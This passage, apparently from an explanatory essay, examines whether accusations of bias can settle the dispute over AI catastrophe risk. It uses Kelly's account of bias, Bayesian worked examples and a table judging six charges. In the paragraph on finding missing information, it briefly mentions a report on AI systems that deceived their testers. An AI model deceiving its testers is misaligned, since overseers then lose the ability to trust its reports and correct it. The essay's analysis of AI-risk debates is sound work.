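This follows from his definition of a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the consequence with a religious student who is sure that his own faith is true but won't say that people with incompatible beliefs are mistaken. The student's position is unstable, because if he is right, they are wrong. Similarly, if you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, you have to think that people who say 0.1% are far too low. If they all repeatedly make the same error, they count as biased. They will think you are biased too, with the same justification.

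Kelly may be right about this, but it doesn't help decide who is right about AI. Each side infers its opponents' bias from its own estimate of the risk, so it can't then use that bias to support the estimate.

Kelly holds that a person who is in fact unbiased is generally in a stronger position to resist doubts raised by disagreement than a person who is biased. In *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024), Matheson objects to letting the unbiased person rely on being unbiased to conclude that the opponent is biased. Kelly defended his view in *Bias Defended* (2024).

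A critical review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a good example against the author's view. A man was born with a reliable inner compass but has no evidence that he has one. At a party, his friends blindfold him, spin him around and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times in a row, but nobody tells him so. The reviewer thinks he is more reliable than somebody who is guessing, but no more rational in believing that he is pointing north. One of the camps in the AI dispute may be like this man, with reliable judgment about AI risk but no evidence that it is reliable. Outsiders can't use that judgment until the camp can show them that it is reliable.

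The reviewer also argues that people can be systematically wrong without being biased. People who once thought that the sun goes around the Earth were following the evidence they had. A basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and misapplies it to both teams is incompetent, but he favors neither. If AI turns out to be harmless, concerned writers will have been wrong but not necessarily biased, and the same goes for skeptics if it turns out to be harmful.

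### Taking someone's word and checking an argument

When Geoffrey Irving says there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all, most readers can't reconstruct how he arrived at that number. They are relying on his judgment, so evidence that he was biased would be a reason to give his estimate less weight.

Gary Marcus objects that nobody knows how to produce reliable training data about a drone war. A reader can look into this without trusting Marcus, and even proof that he found every forecast of rapid change absurd would not weaken the objection. Yudkowsky makes the same point by quoting the writer Robert Pirsig, who remarked that a fool saying the sun is shining doesn't make it dark outside.

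Most writing about AI risk combines arguments that readers can check with personal judgments. Anyone can examine the six premises in Carlsmith's 2021 paper and repeat the multiplication of their probabilities, but the 40% he assigns to the third premise is partly a personal judgment. If you learned that he was easily frightened, you would have a reason to replace the 40% with your own number, but not to discard the premises.

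Bias can also influence which facts a writer mentions. An advocate may list ten true facts and leave out the one that undermines the case, and checking all ten won't reveal this. Ballantyne gives the related example of a juror who knows that a lawyer has sought out experts who will help her side. The juror may sometimes discount what the experts say even if none of them is biased. Similarly, you learn little from a list of famous scientists who fear extinction, or of scientists who don't, unless you know how many others the compiler asked.

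The remedy in such cases is to look for the missing information. A commenter on Alexander's post suggests telling someone that, as a white Christian, they may have missed some information, and then telling them where to find it. This is more polite than "You only believe that because you are a white Christian," which will annoy people. A writer concerned about AI risk could send a skeptic a report on AI systems that deceived their testers, and the skeptic could reply with the record of Yudkowsky's early predictions.

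### How far one opinion should move you

A simple calculation shows how much a bias should weaken someone's testimony. The figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the risk is real, and then you hear one other person's opinion.

If she is a careful judge, she has an 80% chance of being concerned when the risk is real and a 20% chance when it isn't. Imagine 1,000 situations like yours. The risk is real in 100 of them, and she is concerned in 80 of those. It isn't real in the other 900, and she is concerned in 180 of those. So the risk is real in 80 of the 260 situations in which she is concerned, and her concern should raise your estimate from 10% to about 31%.

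Now suppose the judge is easily alarmed, with a 90% chance of being concerned if the risk is real and a 75% chance if it isn't. He is then concerned in 90 of the 100 situations where the risk is real and 675 of the 900 where it isn't. The risk is real in 90 of those 765 situations, so his concern should raise your estimate only slightly, from 10% to about 12%.

A biased skeptic can be just as uninformative, for example if he has a 75% chance of being dismissive when the risk is real and a 90% chance when it isn't. The table also shows what to think when these people say the opposite of what you would expect.

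| What you learn | Chance of this if the risk is real | Chance of this if it isn't | Your new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge is concerned | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Careful judge is dismissive | 20% | 80% | 3% |
| Easily alarmed judge is concerned | 90% | 75% | 12% |
| Easily alarmed judge is dismissive | 10% | 25% | 4% |
| Biased skeptic is dismissive | 75% | 90% | 8% |
| Biased skeptic is concerned | 25% | 10% | 22% |

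The general rule uses odds. Your new odds are your old odds multiplied by the first percentage in the row and divided by the second:

new odds = old odds × P(opinion if real) / P(opinion if not real)

The multiplier is 90/75, or 1.2, for the alarmed judge's concern and 75/90, or about 0.83, for the biased skeptic's dismissal. Their product is exactly 1, so if you hear from both and their mistakes are independent, you are back at 10%.

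A bias explanation can normally do no more than return you to your original estimate. Suppose you trusted the alarmed judge at first and raised your estimate from 10% to 31%. When you learn how easily he is alarmed, you should lower it to 12%. If you learn that he would have been alarmed whatever the facts were, you should lower it to 10%. You shouldn't go below 10%, because you haven't learned anything about AI.

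*When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives the example of a person who believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous, and then learns that she has a virus that makes people believe this. She has lost her reason for the belief, but she hasn't learned that sunlight is safe. A skeptic who says there is nothing to worry about because concerned writers are acting out a science-fiction plot infers too much, as does a concerned writer who treats the skeptics' normalcy bias as a sign of danger. A bias toward concern would be evidence against the risk only in the very odd case where it made people more likely to be concerned when the risk was unreal than when it was real.

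If readers used bias explanations to discredit everyone in both camps, they would be left with their starting estimates of the risk, whether 10% or 0.1%. They would still have to argue about where to start, which in this dispute means arguing about whether AI is more like electricity or the arrival of a new species.

A biased person's opinion can be useful evidence when it goes against their bias. In the example, a biased skeptic who becomes concerned should raise your estimate to 22%. About five easily alarmed judges, each deciding independently, would raise it by the same amount. If Yoshua Bengio really had to overcome his ego to take the risk seriously, as he said, his concern is better evidence than it would be from someone who had always expected the worst. By the same reasoning, an activist who stops worrying about AI deserves more attention than a skeptic who never worried.

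Usually you can't be sure that a person is biased. If the person is equally likely to be careful or easily alarmed, the two sets of figures average 85% and 47.5%, and hearing that the person is concerned should raise your estimate to 17%. Suspecting bias therefore justifies discounting the person's concern, but by less than proof of bias would.

### Four conditions and six charges

A bias explanation can help to decide the dispute over AI risk if it meets four conditions:

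1. There is evidence that the bias acted on the people in question, and not only that people in general have it.
2. We know which way it pushes their estimates and roughly how far.
3. The case for it doesn't rely on the disputed conclusion about how large the risk is.
4. The accusers have put their own side through the same test.

People tend to neglect the second. Eli Lifland, for example, discounted other people's early dates without a measurement of the bias. Todd's check of published forecasts is more useful because knowing the size of an error lets you correct a forecast instead of discarding it. If developments that company leaders expect within six months usually take six to 18 months, you can read "six months" as roughly a year, whether the leaders are vain, hopeful or trying to attract investors.

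Here are the six charges, judged by these conditions.

| Charge | Evidence that it acted on these people | Direction and size | Can one show it without assuming how large the risk is? | The same test for the accusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | None that is direct. The skeptics in the 2023 project expected advanced AI and gave a 30% chance of severe harm | Estimates too low, size unknown | Only if skeptics ignore evidence that they had said would move them | Do concerned writers lower their estimates when the abilities they fear don't appear? |
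| Absurdity heuristic | Carlsmith reports it in himself. For skeptics there are only scattered remarks | Estimates too low, size unknown | Yes, if their estimates keep rising after events they expected | Do concerned writers' estimates keep falling after events they expected? |
| Scope insensitivity | Good for the public, none for skeptics who think the risk tiny | Too little concern, with no clear effect on the probability | Mostly, though it depends on whether future people count | Do concerned writers notice when their huge numbers are wrong? Bostrom was out by a factor of ten billion |
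| Availability, fed by science fiction | Weak. Film images barely changed support for AI, and nobody has measured the effect on experts' estimates | Could be either | Yes, by showing different films to randomly chosen groups | Have films in which the heroes win reassured skeptics? |
| Pascal's mugging | Good for the people who quoted 10^52 to Matthews, none for those who say 10% | Too much weight on the stakes, with no effect on the probability | Yes, if the critic uses the accused person's own probability | Do skeptics ignore equally small risks in other fields? |
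| Conjunction fallacy | None. Nobody has caught a concerned writer rating a story above one of its own parts | Too high for a single story, but people also underestimate dangers with many causes | Yes, because the rule of probability holds whatever the risk is | Do the skeptics' reassurances need many steps too? |

The charges of scope insensitivity and Pascal's mugging have the best evidence behind them, but that evidence concerns members of the public who rank extinction below homelessness and conference-goers who would have given money at almost any probability. These people are peripheral to the dispute, so neither charge helps a reader choose between Irving's estimate and LeCun's.

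The conjunction fallacy is the easiest of the six to check, because a critic needs only the accused writer's text. The critic can look for a place where the writer gives a detailed story a higher probability than one of its parts. Yudkowsky pointed out that making this charge also leads the critic back to the story's details.
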